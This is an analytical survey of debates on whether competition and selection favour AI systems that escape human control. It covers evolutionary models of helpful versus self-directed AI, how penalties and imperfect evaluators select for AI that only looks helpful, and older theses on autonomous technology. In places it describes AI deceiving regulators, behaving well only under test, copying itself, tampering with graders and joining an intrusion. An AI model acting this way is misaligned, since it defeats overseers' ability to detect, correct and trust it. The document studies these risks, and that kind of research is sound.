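Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more successors, including animal breeding. But the tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, yet most breeds are friendly because people rarely breed dogs that attack them.

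On this view, a population is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and it goes feral when they lose that control. AI companies still decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine* that the companies also rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide, and that users have complained that overly cautious models are boring. Even if the objection is right, domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could similarly breed AI to kill.

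Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that people who select AI under competitive pressure have little choice. He sees no useful difference between natural selection and a developer keeping whichever model is most competitive. A developer who selects against selfish traits may lose to one who doesn't. By the time people notice a problem, they may depend too heavily on the system to replace it.

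This answer shows that competition limits developers' choices, but not that it pushes them toward AI that disobeys its owners. Competing breeders of guide dogs would try to produce calm, obedient dogs because their customers need them. Boudry makes a similar argument about aviation, a competitive industry that has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. He adds that rival governments may want lethal weapons, but not weapons that turn on the people who built them.

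However, an AI can obey its owner while escaping public control. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law would obey its company by deceiving regulators. A company might even end up with such agents unintentionally, if it kept whichever ones made the most money without checking how. Aviation is a poor guide to these cases because passengers hear about crashes, but customers may never learn that a firm has hidden its pollution. The breeding objection is therefore strong against the idea that competition favors AI that turns on its owners, but much weaker against the idea that it favors AI that escapes public control.

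### Traits that breeders can't see

Breeders can select only against behavior they notice. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because aggressive people often behave well when they might be caught. An AI that recognized a test could likewise behave well during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced emissions only during official tests.

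Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. That is right, but natural selection explains how variants spread, not how they originate. Flawed training might produce the first slightly selfish models, and the experiments on o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to its users. Boudry and Friederich also say that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

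In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels offered a possible reason in a *PNAS* paper on "evolvable AI". Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. So they agree with Boudry and Friederich that control over reproduction is crucial, but they think breeding AI differs from breeding livestock.

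HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI development with animal breeding. Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, and a sheep that grows more wool is no better at escaping. AI developers mainly want greater cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping from them. Any imperfect control adds to the problem because the systems it fails to catch survive, just as resistant bacteria survive antibiotics. The harm wouldn't require superhuman intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

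Boudry responds in the same journal that the three researchers exaggerate how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that developers will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing the failure. A billion tasks in ordinary use would produce about a thousand such failures.

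The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do it. Müller and colleagues claim that these abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, not that evolution produced them. For such evolution to begin, the copies would still have to escape removal, obtain computing power and differ in ways that their own copies inherited. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without mutating.

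Both sides consider feral AI dangerous. Boudry himself observes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. The two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody defines measurable thresholds. They would assess the agent together with the software around it, because a model that can't copy itself might run inside a system that can.

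### Selection among a few developers

A small number of companies make most of the leading AI models, so there may be little variation for natural selection to act on. Hendrycks expects variation to come from users, who adapt general models to their own needs. Two companies can run the same model with different instructions, tools and permissions. If the company with looser permissions does better, others can copy its settings without any change to the model.

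But a few developers can limit how much the underlying models differ. Hendrycks cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. In the earlier example, selection raised the evading share by about 4.5 percentage points when half the agents evaded checks. If only 1% did, the same advantage would raise their share by just 0.2 points in the first generation. A developer can also retrain a model and replace all the copies it hosts at once, though models that anyone can download and modify are harder to replace.

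Hendrycks's optimistic scenario is an extreme case of concentration. A fictional laboratory called OpenMind invents human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough that nobody else develops a rival. Its researchers are careful and incorruptible, so nearly all advanced AI turns out as they intended. He finds this highly improbable, and it does require exceptional researchers. The scenario could also go badly if less admirable people were in charge, since almost every user would depend on them.

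Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A process is more clearly Darwinian when success depends on the individual's own features instead of accidents, and less clearly so when designers make large, planned changes. Luck matters more when only a handful of developers compete, since one company might win just because it secured better chips.

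They also think that selection weakens somewhat when developers borrow improvements from one another, because borrowing mixes separate lines of descent. But Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from quite different lineages, without waiting for the right mutations. This suggests that borrowing can strengthen selection instead. Borrowing among AI developers could spread a way around safety checks as quickly as a good safety method.

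### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a simpler objection soon after the paper appeared. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he argues that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He adds that demand for ruthless AI might vary by industry, but questions whether bots used in finance would end the world.

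Hendrycks agrees that being useful helps AI spread, but adds that merely appearing useful can too. Customers can easily tell whether an AI booked the right flight, but they would find it much harder to judge advice about a twenty-year investment and might prefer whichever system sounded most reassuring. Cowen's point is therefore strongest for tasks where people soon find out whether the AI did well.

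Cowen also suggests that people could discipline AI with contracts, as employers do with workers. Suppose a taxi owner rents out a car for a fixed daily fee and the driver keeps all the fares. The driver gets the full reward for working harder, so the owner doesn't have to watch. If the driver doesn't mind risk, this arrangement can produce as good a result as perfect supervision would, which economists call first-best. If AI systems did mind risk, Cowen would expect them to shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work.

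Such a contract works only if the AI wants something that people can give or withhold. It also doesn't protect anyone outside the deal. An AI rewarded for profit has a reason to break rules when nobody is watching, as in the "don't get caught" story, just as a driver who keeps all the fares has a reason to speed. Contracts might therefore keep AI useful to its owners without keeping it under wider human oversight.

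Cowen's most damaging criticism is that the paper contains no model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Hendrycks uses the Price equation to support his general conditions but never estimates its terms for AI. The argument can't justify a particular probability of disaster without rough estimates of how much faster evasive AI spreads and how often developers can find and correct it. Cowen reports that Hendrycks put that probability above 80%. Lo and Zhao have since built a model of when selection would favor AI that helps people.

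### Merger instead of replacement

Hendrycks treats people and AI as separate populations that may end up competing. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarizes a proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that growing dependence could turn people and AI into an integrated unit on which selection acts as a whole. They mainly compare this to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants.

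Dependence alone wouldn't make people and AI a single evolutionary individual. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on the way they are organized. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how this might happen. Parents' AI devices would pass their algorithms to devices assigned to the children, so children would inherit an AI partner along with their genes. Today people change AI providers whenever they like, and children don't inherit their parents' assistants.

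The way AI spreads would also affect whether it helped people. If an AI could spread only from parent to child, it would do best when the family had many healthy children. An AI that could also copy itself to strangers could spread even while harming its original family, as an infectious disease does. The hope of a cooperative merger therefore depends on AI no longer copying itself to anyone with a computer, which it already does easily. Hendrycks doubts that this partnership would last without artificial restrictions, because AI that did without people would be more efficient.

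Whole societies could also become the competing units. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reads the proposal as a prediction that competition between cultures will turn into faster competition between combinations of cultures and AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to replace or dominate people if people lose control. They think this could happen simply because people and AI need the same resources.

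Even a successful merger might not preserve human oversight. According to a press release from idw, a German science news service, many of evolution's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, though institutions will probably shape the outcome more than technology does. One of the microbes in the ancient merger became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It has been extremely successful by the standard of fitness, since nearly every animal and plant cell contains its descendants, but it can no longer live on its own.

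## A mathematical model of when selection favors AI that helps people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides the kind of model that Cowen found missing from Hendrycks's paper. Lo and Zhao, of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, model families of AI systems that compete for growth and ask when the families that help people will win. They find that these families win only if helping gives them a benefit that their unhelpful rivals don't get. Dependence on people, which Samuel Butler thought in 1863 might make machines kind, isn't enough by itself.

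### Two kinds of AI and one kind of disaster

A lineage is a family of AI systems that share a design or training recipe, such as successive versions of one company's model. Lo and Zhao measure a lineage's size in instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. They measure time in generations, which are cycles of training and deployment that each last three months to a year.

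In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or helpful (the paper's word is "aligned"). A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more copies, while a helpful one first spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. Each lineage passes on a fixed probability that an instance will help. The model only tracks which lineages grow, so the AI systems don't have to care about people or plan ahead.

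The copies in a lineage rely on the same trained model, data centers and power supply, so one failure can hit all of them. Such a failure strikes with probability *p* in each generation, and afterwards an instance leaves copies only if something restores it. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If they always pick the helpful ones, *s* is 1, and if they can't tell the difference or don't care, it is 1/2. Restoration by people is worth *h* copies. The lineage's own ability to recover is worth *a* copies to every instance. If a self-directed instance makes *m* copies in a normal generation, the averages are:

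| | Failure (probability *p*) | Normal generation (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *sh* + *a* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)*h* + *a* | *m* |

### Helping as insurance

Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations, helping reduces growth by 5%, people always restore the right instances, and the lineage can't restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. A lineage whose instances all help survives but loses 5% of its growth in every normal generation. If 40% of the instances help, the lineage loses only 2% in normal generations and still recovers from failures, though from a smaller base. Over 100 generations with two failures, it ends up about 3.4 times as large as the lineage whose instances all help.

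Because gains and losses multiply over time, the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth. If a share *f* of its instances help, that average is:

*p* ln(*fh*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *cf*))

It reaches its maximum where *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. Here that is 0.02/0.05, or 40%. Allowing for mistakes by people and for self-restoration gives the full formula:

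*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/*r*, where *r* = 2*s* − 1

Selection favors no helping when the result is below 0, and helping by every instance when it is above 1. The term *p*/*c* represents the value of the insurance, which rises as failures become more common and falls as helping becomes more burdensome. The term with (1 − *s*) represents the restoration that self-directed instances get without helping. The term with *a*/*h* reflects the lineage's ability to recover without people.

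If people restore the right instances 90% of the time, the helpful share falls from 40% to about 28%. It is zero when accuracy is below about 77.5%. Self-restoration has a similar effect. With perfect accuracy, the helpful share is about 11% when *a*/*h* is 0.3 and zero when *a*/*h* is above about 0.41. At that threshold, most of a lineage's potential recovery still depends on people, but selection no longer favors helping them. The two effects add up, so at 90% accuracy the helpful share reaches zero when *a*/*h* is only about 0.23.

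Helping can't spread merely because it makes people richer or healthier. Suppose helpful AI lets people restore twice as many instances after a failure, but they pick those instances at random. Rival lineages then recover just as well as the helpful one, without giving up the 5%.

The formula leaves out rewards in normal generations, such as money, data or hardware. Lo and Zhao show that selection favors every instance helping if *r* times the reward is at least *c*. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 6.25% of an instance's normal earnings would raise the share of instances that help from 28% to 100%. For AI that sells its services to people, such rewards may matter more than insurance, since customers can pay for useful work every day and mass failures should be rare.

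### How a lineage stops needing people

A lineage can pay for its own recovery, for instance by keeping backups on spare hardware. At 90% accuracy, an instance that spends 5% of its earnings on helping can expect people to give it 0.8*h* more copies after a failure, or 0.16*h* for every 1% it spends. If spending 1% on backups would restore more than 0.16*h* copies, selection favors backups alone, and the helpful share drops from 28% to zero in one step.

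Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people have a fixed total capacity to restore AI, the average instance receives less help from them as the population grows. With perfect targeting, the helpful share is about 30% when *a*/*h* is 0.1. If the AI population quadruples, *a*/*h* rises to 0.4 and the helpful share falls below 1%. Helping disappears permanently only if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures shrink the AI population, and helping may return. Some repairs don't become scarcer as the population grows, because a single software patch can serve every copy.

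### Who pays for the checking?

To restore the right instances, people have to check what each one did. This oversight takes time and resources, but people who did none of it can also benefit from more helpful AI. That makes more helpful AI what economists call a public good, and it gives everyone a reason to leave the oversight to others.

Lo and Zhao imagine two groups of people, one that spends resources checking AI instances before restoring them and another that restores instances at random. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, the checkers always do worse, and their share of the population shrinks toward zero. As they disappear, restoration becomes random and selection stops favoring helpful AI.

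Checking can survive if checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only when enough people take part. In the worked example, the population's average accuracy has to exceed about 77.5% before selection favors any helping. Checkers who never make mistakes would have to make up more than 55% of the population, and checkers who are right 90% of the time would have to make up about 69%. Below these levels, checking produces no helpful AI, so checkers have no benefit to keep.

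The model treats checking as a trait that people inherit, which would normally take many human generations to spread or vanish. Firms could respond to the same incentive much faster. For example, a cloud company that investigates AI agents before restarting them pays for the investigators, while its competitors also benefit from any improvement in how agents behave. Its managers could respond by ending the investigations within a year.

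### What penalties select for

People can also refuse to deploy, fund or copy AI they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty, the fraction of its copies that an instance loses when evaluators classify it as self-directed. They leave out failures and rewards, and add two types of AI. One spends resources to look helpful, and the other spends resources to copy itself through channels people don't control.

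In their example, helping costs 10% of an instance's growth, looking helpful costs 15% and escaping control costs 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the instances that are openly self-directed or genuinely helpful. The growth of each type, relative to a self-directed instance that faces no penalty, is:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Looks helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
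| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Genuine helpfulness grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, a self-directed instance loses less from the penalty than it would from helping. A stronger penalty hurts helpful instances more each time evaluators misjudge them, but it never applies to an instance that has spent resources to look helpful.

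The danger from strong penalties therefore depends on how often evaluators are wrong. With an error rate of 5% instead of 10%, even the maximum penalty would leave helpful AI slightly ahead. But if looking helpful took less effort than helping, no penalty would put helpful AI ahead. More accurate evaluation may do more good than harsher penalties, especially if it also makes pretending harder.

AI systems have already tried to evade evaluators. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI test involving about 1,200 agents. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and that about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that current agents can behave this way, but it doesn't show that competition or penalties taught them to.

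Successful control may have only a temporary effect. Suppose the penalties end, and people then restore AI at random and offer no rewards. If helping reduces an AI's fitness by 5% and AI goes through 50 generations for each human one, the ratio of fully helpful instances to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

If people keep targeting their restoration, the helpful share can decline slowly enough to mislead them. In three simulated cases, the average share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after control ended, although selection eventually favored shares of 48%, 20% and 38%. It typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels.

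Control also requires people who can manage without AI. Lo and Zhao treat this independence as another kind of insurance. Suppose it reduces people's growth by 30%, and AI fails in one human generation out of ten. Selection then favors independence in about a third of people (0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33). If the penalty people can impose shrinks in proportion, a maximum penalty of 50% becomes about 17%. That is too weak to favor helpful AI when helping reduces the AI's growth by 20%, even if evaluators never make mistakes. More reliable AI would weaken control further, because rarer failures give people less reason to stay independent.

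### Is the favored amount of help enough?

In the model, helpful AI makes the human population grow faster and self-directed AI makes it grow more slowly. Both effects increase as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the effects can grow without limit and an instance does as much harm when self-directed as it does good when helpful, people need a helpful share above 50%, so the 40% from the worked example wouldn't be enough. An AI population able to outgrow people without human help could keep a 40% helpful share while the human population shrank to nothing.

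The outcome can depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which made helping more valuable. In 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, the helpful share rose within ten human generations above the level people needed. Early failures improved people's chances by slowing the growth of AI. If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction in this model, because a shrinking human population restores less AI and each failure then cuts the AI population more deeply.

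However, Lo and Zhao assume the harm from self-directed AI instead of deriving it. A self-directed instance in their model puts all its earnings into growth, which doesn't by itself hurt anyone. It might hurt people by competing with them for land and energy, but the model doesn't include that competition. If self-directed instances did a quarter as much harm as helpful ones did good, people would need a helpful share of only 20% to survive, and 40% would be plenty. If they did no harm, people would survive whatever the share. The conclusion about extinction therefore depends heavily on how much harm self-directed instances do relative to the good that helpful ones do, which nobody has measured.

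Lo and Zhao invented the other numbers too. They drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose, with failure probabilities from 0.1% to 5% and costs of helping from 2% to 50%. They assumed that AI couldn't restore itself and that people offered no rewards. The favored helpful share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal earnings raised that to 36.4%. Self-restoration had the opposite effect. With *a*/*h* at 0.1, selection favored not helping at all in 95% of the combinations. Lo and Zhao warn against reading these percentages as probabilities of real outcomes.

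The failure probability is particularly hard to estimate because the mathematical model requires a failure that eliminates every AI instance that nobody restores. An ordinary outage doesn't do that, since a company whose servers go down for a day still has its trained AI model in storage.

It also matters who restores agents after a failure. The model treats people as one population with a common interest in helpful AI. It leaves out developers, who are the competitors in models of safety regulation in an AI race. After a real failure, developers would probably restart whatever made them the most money. An agent that made its owner money at the public's expense would then have the same protection as a helpful one.

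### If all the copies act alike

The insurance argument works only if some instances in a lineage help while others don't. But copies of one model might all respond to the same situation in the same way. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider lineages whose instances all make the same choice in each generation. Such a lineage can't spread its risk, so selection favors either all instances helping or none helping, unless the two options are tied.

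With failures at 2%, a cost of 5% and no self-restoration, selection favors full helping only if people's accuracy is above about 92.5%. At 90% accuracy, no instances help, instead of the formula's 28%. With perfect targeting, every instance helps instead of 40% of them, as long as *a*/*h* is below about 0.09. The formula's moderate percentages therefore depend on a kind of variety within a lineage that real AI systems may not have.

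### AI that learns or designs its successors

In the restoration model, each lineage keeps the same probability of helping forever, so no new type can appear.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) allow AI to learn. Their agents choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only the agents that make the rewarded choice leave copies. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. An agent that always completes the task has the best odds of making the rewarded choice, but a lineage of such agents dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its agents complete the task and 20% follow the rule, although an agent then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time.

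Now suppose developers move these agents into an automated test that rewards only finished tasks. If people have rewarded following a rule 100 times in some situation and never rewarded breaking it, about 100 rounds of the test will pass before half the agents break it. But if an evaluator checks one agent per round, the chance of having seen at least one violation passes 50% after 12 rounds. With 1,000 earlier rewards, the figures are 1,000 rounds and 37 rounds. Long training among people thus preserves an agent's usual behavior much better than it prevents occasional violations. Agents that give more weight to recent experience unlearn the rule sooner, however long their earlier training.

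Brennan and colleagues also trained five small neural networks. Only one came close to matching how often people rewarded each choice. It learned to predict which choice people would reward and kept training on its whole history. Networks that simply repeated their own rewarded actions, as in basic reinforcement learning, moved toward always making whichever choice people usually rewarded. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that large language models would do the same.

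Learning and search can also speed up adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares AI that changes only through selection, AI that passes on what it has learned, and AI that also tests variants of itself and keeps the best. When learning is effective enough, AI that tests variants adapts fastest and AI that relies on selection alone adapts slowest. Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation. But if the test measures the wrong thing, more search only produces the wrong behavior sooner, while the measured scores keep improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. In the restoration model, AI that searches this way might find backups that need few resources, or convincing ways to look helpful, before people improve their checks.

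*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors. Fitness doesn't have to rise, because people have nothing better to choose if every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that will only ever make further copies. These copies preserve earlier successes if a redesign goes badly. Even then, high average fitness wouldn't prevent a disaster if one bad program could cause it.

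Higher fitness may also be bad for people. In one of Harris's examples, fitness is the sum of a program's usefulness and its success at deceiving human evaluators. If usefulness contributes at most 10 points and deception at most 5, only a program with the maximum of both reaches 15. Under the same two conditions, selection pushes both toward their limits. This result assumes that a program can become more deceptive without becoming less useful. If deception took resources away from useful work, selection might favor less of it. The model also leaves out programs that communicate with each other, combine parts of different designs, or adapt to what people do.

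Harris suggests giving out computing power based on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human judges. This remedy could recreate the problem that Brennan and colleagues describe, because a score for finished tasks doesn't reflect compliance with rules of conduct unless somebody finds a way to measure it. The remedy would also be hard to combine with restoration as a reward for helping, which requires someone to judge which AI systems helped.

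## Older theses that technology advances by its own momentum

Lo and Zhao's finding that dependence on people doesn't by itself favor helpful AI responds to a suggestion about machines made in 1863. People feared losing control of what they build long before AI, but competition plays a smaller role in most older versions of that fear. If technology also escapes control for other reasons, ending the competition between firms or states wouldn't be enough to preserve human oversight.

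### Butler's machines and the people who tend them

The English writer Samuel Butler made the 1863 suggestion while living in New Zealand. He had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanization and evolution. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* (The Press, 1863) under the pseudonym Cellarius.

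Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and remarked that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants. He thought "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection does for living things. Watches, for example, had descended from bulky thirteenth-century clocks, and if everyone came to prefer watches, clocks would become extinct.

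In Butler's account, human choices drive the process without anyone choosing where it leads. Each improvement makes machines a little more powerful or a little better at regulating themselves, and each year more people spend their lives tending them. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

He thought that might be quite comfortable. People generally treat their animals well because they need them, and machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. But he noticed that this dependence would end if machines learned to reproduce, and that people had every reason to help them do it. He closes his letter by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had already begun.

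In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler expanded the argument into a treatise by a philosopher in an imaginary country. The philosopher considers the objection that machines must always remain servants because any machine that fails to serve people will go extinct. He replies that people can no longer do without machines, and would die out within six weeks if they lost all of them and all knowledge of how to make more.

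Butler's philosopher also gives competition a role. He says machines can't struggle against each other as animals do, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who fails to encourage good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind his rivals. This is close to the modern argument about AI, although he mentions it only in passing and worries more about how fast machines are improving.

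In one passage about people's power to stop machines, an engine driver stops his train where his employers have told him to, or when something blocks the line, although he seems free to stop it whenever he likes. His choice is limited because he depends on his wages for food and warmth, much as the engine depends on coal. An employee who can switch off an AI agent, but would then have to explain the lost business, is in a similar position.

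The philosopher expects people to lose their supremacy too gradually to resent it, and most of them to accept any arrangement that brings "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate". He objects because he can't bear the thought that another kind of being might surpass his descendants, even if it treated them kindly.

A rival author in the novel replies that machines are just extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. But the Erewhonians side with the philosopher. After years of argument over a mangle that washerwomen use, they agree to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include it. Civil war kills about half the population, and the opponents of machines fight it with the most advanced weapons available and invent several new ones.

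The ban then lasts for centuries, so the novel describes a successful reversal, though one that does appalling harm. Butler did not offer it as a program. He had written a second newspaper article that treated machines from "a different point of view", and he used it in the novel too.

### Ellul and the one best way

In *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. The term covers filing systems, advertising campaigns and methods of teaching children to read, as well as machines.

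Ellul argues that the choice between techniques has become automatic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon can choose between an older operation and a newer one that raises the number of patients who recover from 90 to 95 in 100 and shortens their hospital stay from six days to three. The surgeon may prefer the older operation because he has spent twenty years perfecting it. But once the figures are known, patients ask for the newer one, the hospital plans its beds around it, and colleagues start to regard the older one as negligent. In Ellul's view, the surgeon has no more choice here than in whether 4 is greater than 3, and has become "a device for recording effects and results".

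Suppose the newer operation has a higher recovery rate but also leaves more patients in lasting pain. No calculation can settle how much pain an extra recovery is worth. Ellul's answer to such cases is that when people abandon a productive method, they have simply found it less efficient from another point of view, as when companies break up factories that have grown too concentrated. But somebody has to choose the point of view, and patients, surgeons and insurers may well choose different ones. The choice of method is automatic only after people have agreed on what to measure.

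Ellul's argument does depend on competition when he describes how automatic choice also works against people who don't use technique at all. A politician who relies on instinct faces opponents who use a tested method. Ellul thinks the politician must either adopt such a method or lose, just as only propaganda can effectively counter propaganda.

Ellul also claims that technique augments itself, and he states this as two laws: within a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically. The growth comes from combining techniques. A hundred techniques can form 4,950 pairs and two hundred can form 19,900, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a fixed share of pairs led to something new, growth would be faster than geometric. But somebody has to find and test the combinations, and the supply of researchers and money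 may not keep up.

Solutions also create new technical problems. Garbage-disposal units made housework easier but polluted rivers with food waste, so engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water. Ellul argues that individual inventors matter less and less to this process. By 1939, he writes, atomic research had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, France and the United States. In his view "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative", though he adds that nearly everyone is enthusiastic about technical progress and works to advance it.

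### Independence from morals and politics

Ellul also argues that technique is autonomous, meaning that moral and political judgments no longer direct it. One of his examples is the police. In 1951 the head of the Paris police described files on everyone the police had ever suspected of anything, including people who had never faced legal proceedings. Ellul attributes this to the pursuit of efficiency rather than to a tyrant. In his account, the most efficient way to be sure of catching criminals is to watch everybody, and rules that protect the innocent then look like obstacles.

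His account of the atomic bomb is less convincing. He quotes the politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about it, "Since it was possible, it was necessary", and calls this a master phrase for all technical evolution. He argues that the bomb had to come before nuclear power because it was the easier problem. But he also calls the state's action "the deciding factor in atomic research" and says that all the research would have stopped without military funding. If so, governments could have prevented the bomb, but only by giving up nuclear power too.

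Ellul expected technique to remove people from its operations, mainly for the sake of accuracy. He reports that 10% of telephone calls went to wrong numbers because of human error, and that automatic pilots were already landing some supersonic aircraft in 1952. He argues that people get tired and discouraged and make unpredictable choices, and that they combine well with technique "only if man has no responsibility". On this view, an organization with no rivals would still remove human checks wherever machines made fewer mistakes. This is a serious alternative to the competitive explanation, and it may be the better one for some routine tasks.

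Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In a foreword written in 1964, he called his forecast a probability and named three events that could overturn it: a general war, a decision by enough people to assert their freedom against technique, or an intervention by God. This is hard to reconcile with the final chapter, where he says of the technical world that "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He also dismisses the hope of giving technology new goals, on the grounds that technicians would accept only goals they could calculate.

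### Winner on drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul seriously but wanted to explain the loss of control without treating technology as a mysterious force. He described several ordinary processes that people could interrupt but usually don't.

Winner uses the term "technological drift" for the way many inventions interact with results that nobody foresaw. Philosophers have warned since ancient Greece that actions have unforeseen results, but Winner argues that modern societies rely on this unpredictability. People expect a new technology to turn out more useful than its inventors planned, so they seldom try to limit its effects in advance. They also accept the harmful surprises to get the good ones. He calls this "a voluntary determinism".

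Drift is a problem for democracies because they count on people to organize to defend their interests. People often don't learn that a technology threatens their interests until it has already harmed them, and by then they can ask for compensation but can't easily reverse the change. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", after the habit of shutting the barn door once the horses have gone.

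The technological imperative concerns what a technology needs to work. Cars require factories, mechanics, fuel and highways. Donor hearts became scarce as soon as surgeons could transplant them. A society that comes to depend on electric power has to keep building power plants, and anyone who objects seems to be attacking the necessities of life. People may have chosen the original technology freely without realizing how many later decisions they were also making.

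Reverse adaptation is Winner's term for changing the ends to suit the available means. It can start with measurement. American high schools prepared students for multiple-choice college entrance tests, which a computer could score but which required no writing. Students' writing seemed to be getting worse, and an official of the testing organization said teachers had warned that if the tests left out writing, it "won't be valued in the schools". Christiano gives a similar example of a police force that lowers reported crime, but there the residents still want less actual crime. In Winner's example, nobody may object, because the schools' own aims shift toward what the test can measure.

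Large organizations depend on suppliers, customers and voters whom they don't control. This makes planning risky, so they try to control these outsiders. They also try to control the goals that society sets for them, which are another source of uncertainty. After NASA had landed astronauts on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, missions to other planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner noticed that the basic argument each time was that the country shouldn't break up such a capable team. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

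Winner doesn't claim that every large organization behaves this way. Those that do often become harder to control by escaping competition, for example by buying their suppliers or signing long contracts with the government. A monopoly could therefore undergo reverse adaptation at least as easily as a firm in a crowded market. An AI system might have a similar effect inside a single company if managers who bought it to help with their existing goals gradually came to prefer goals it can pursue without human input.

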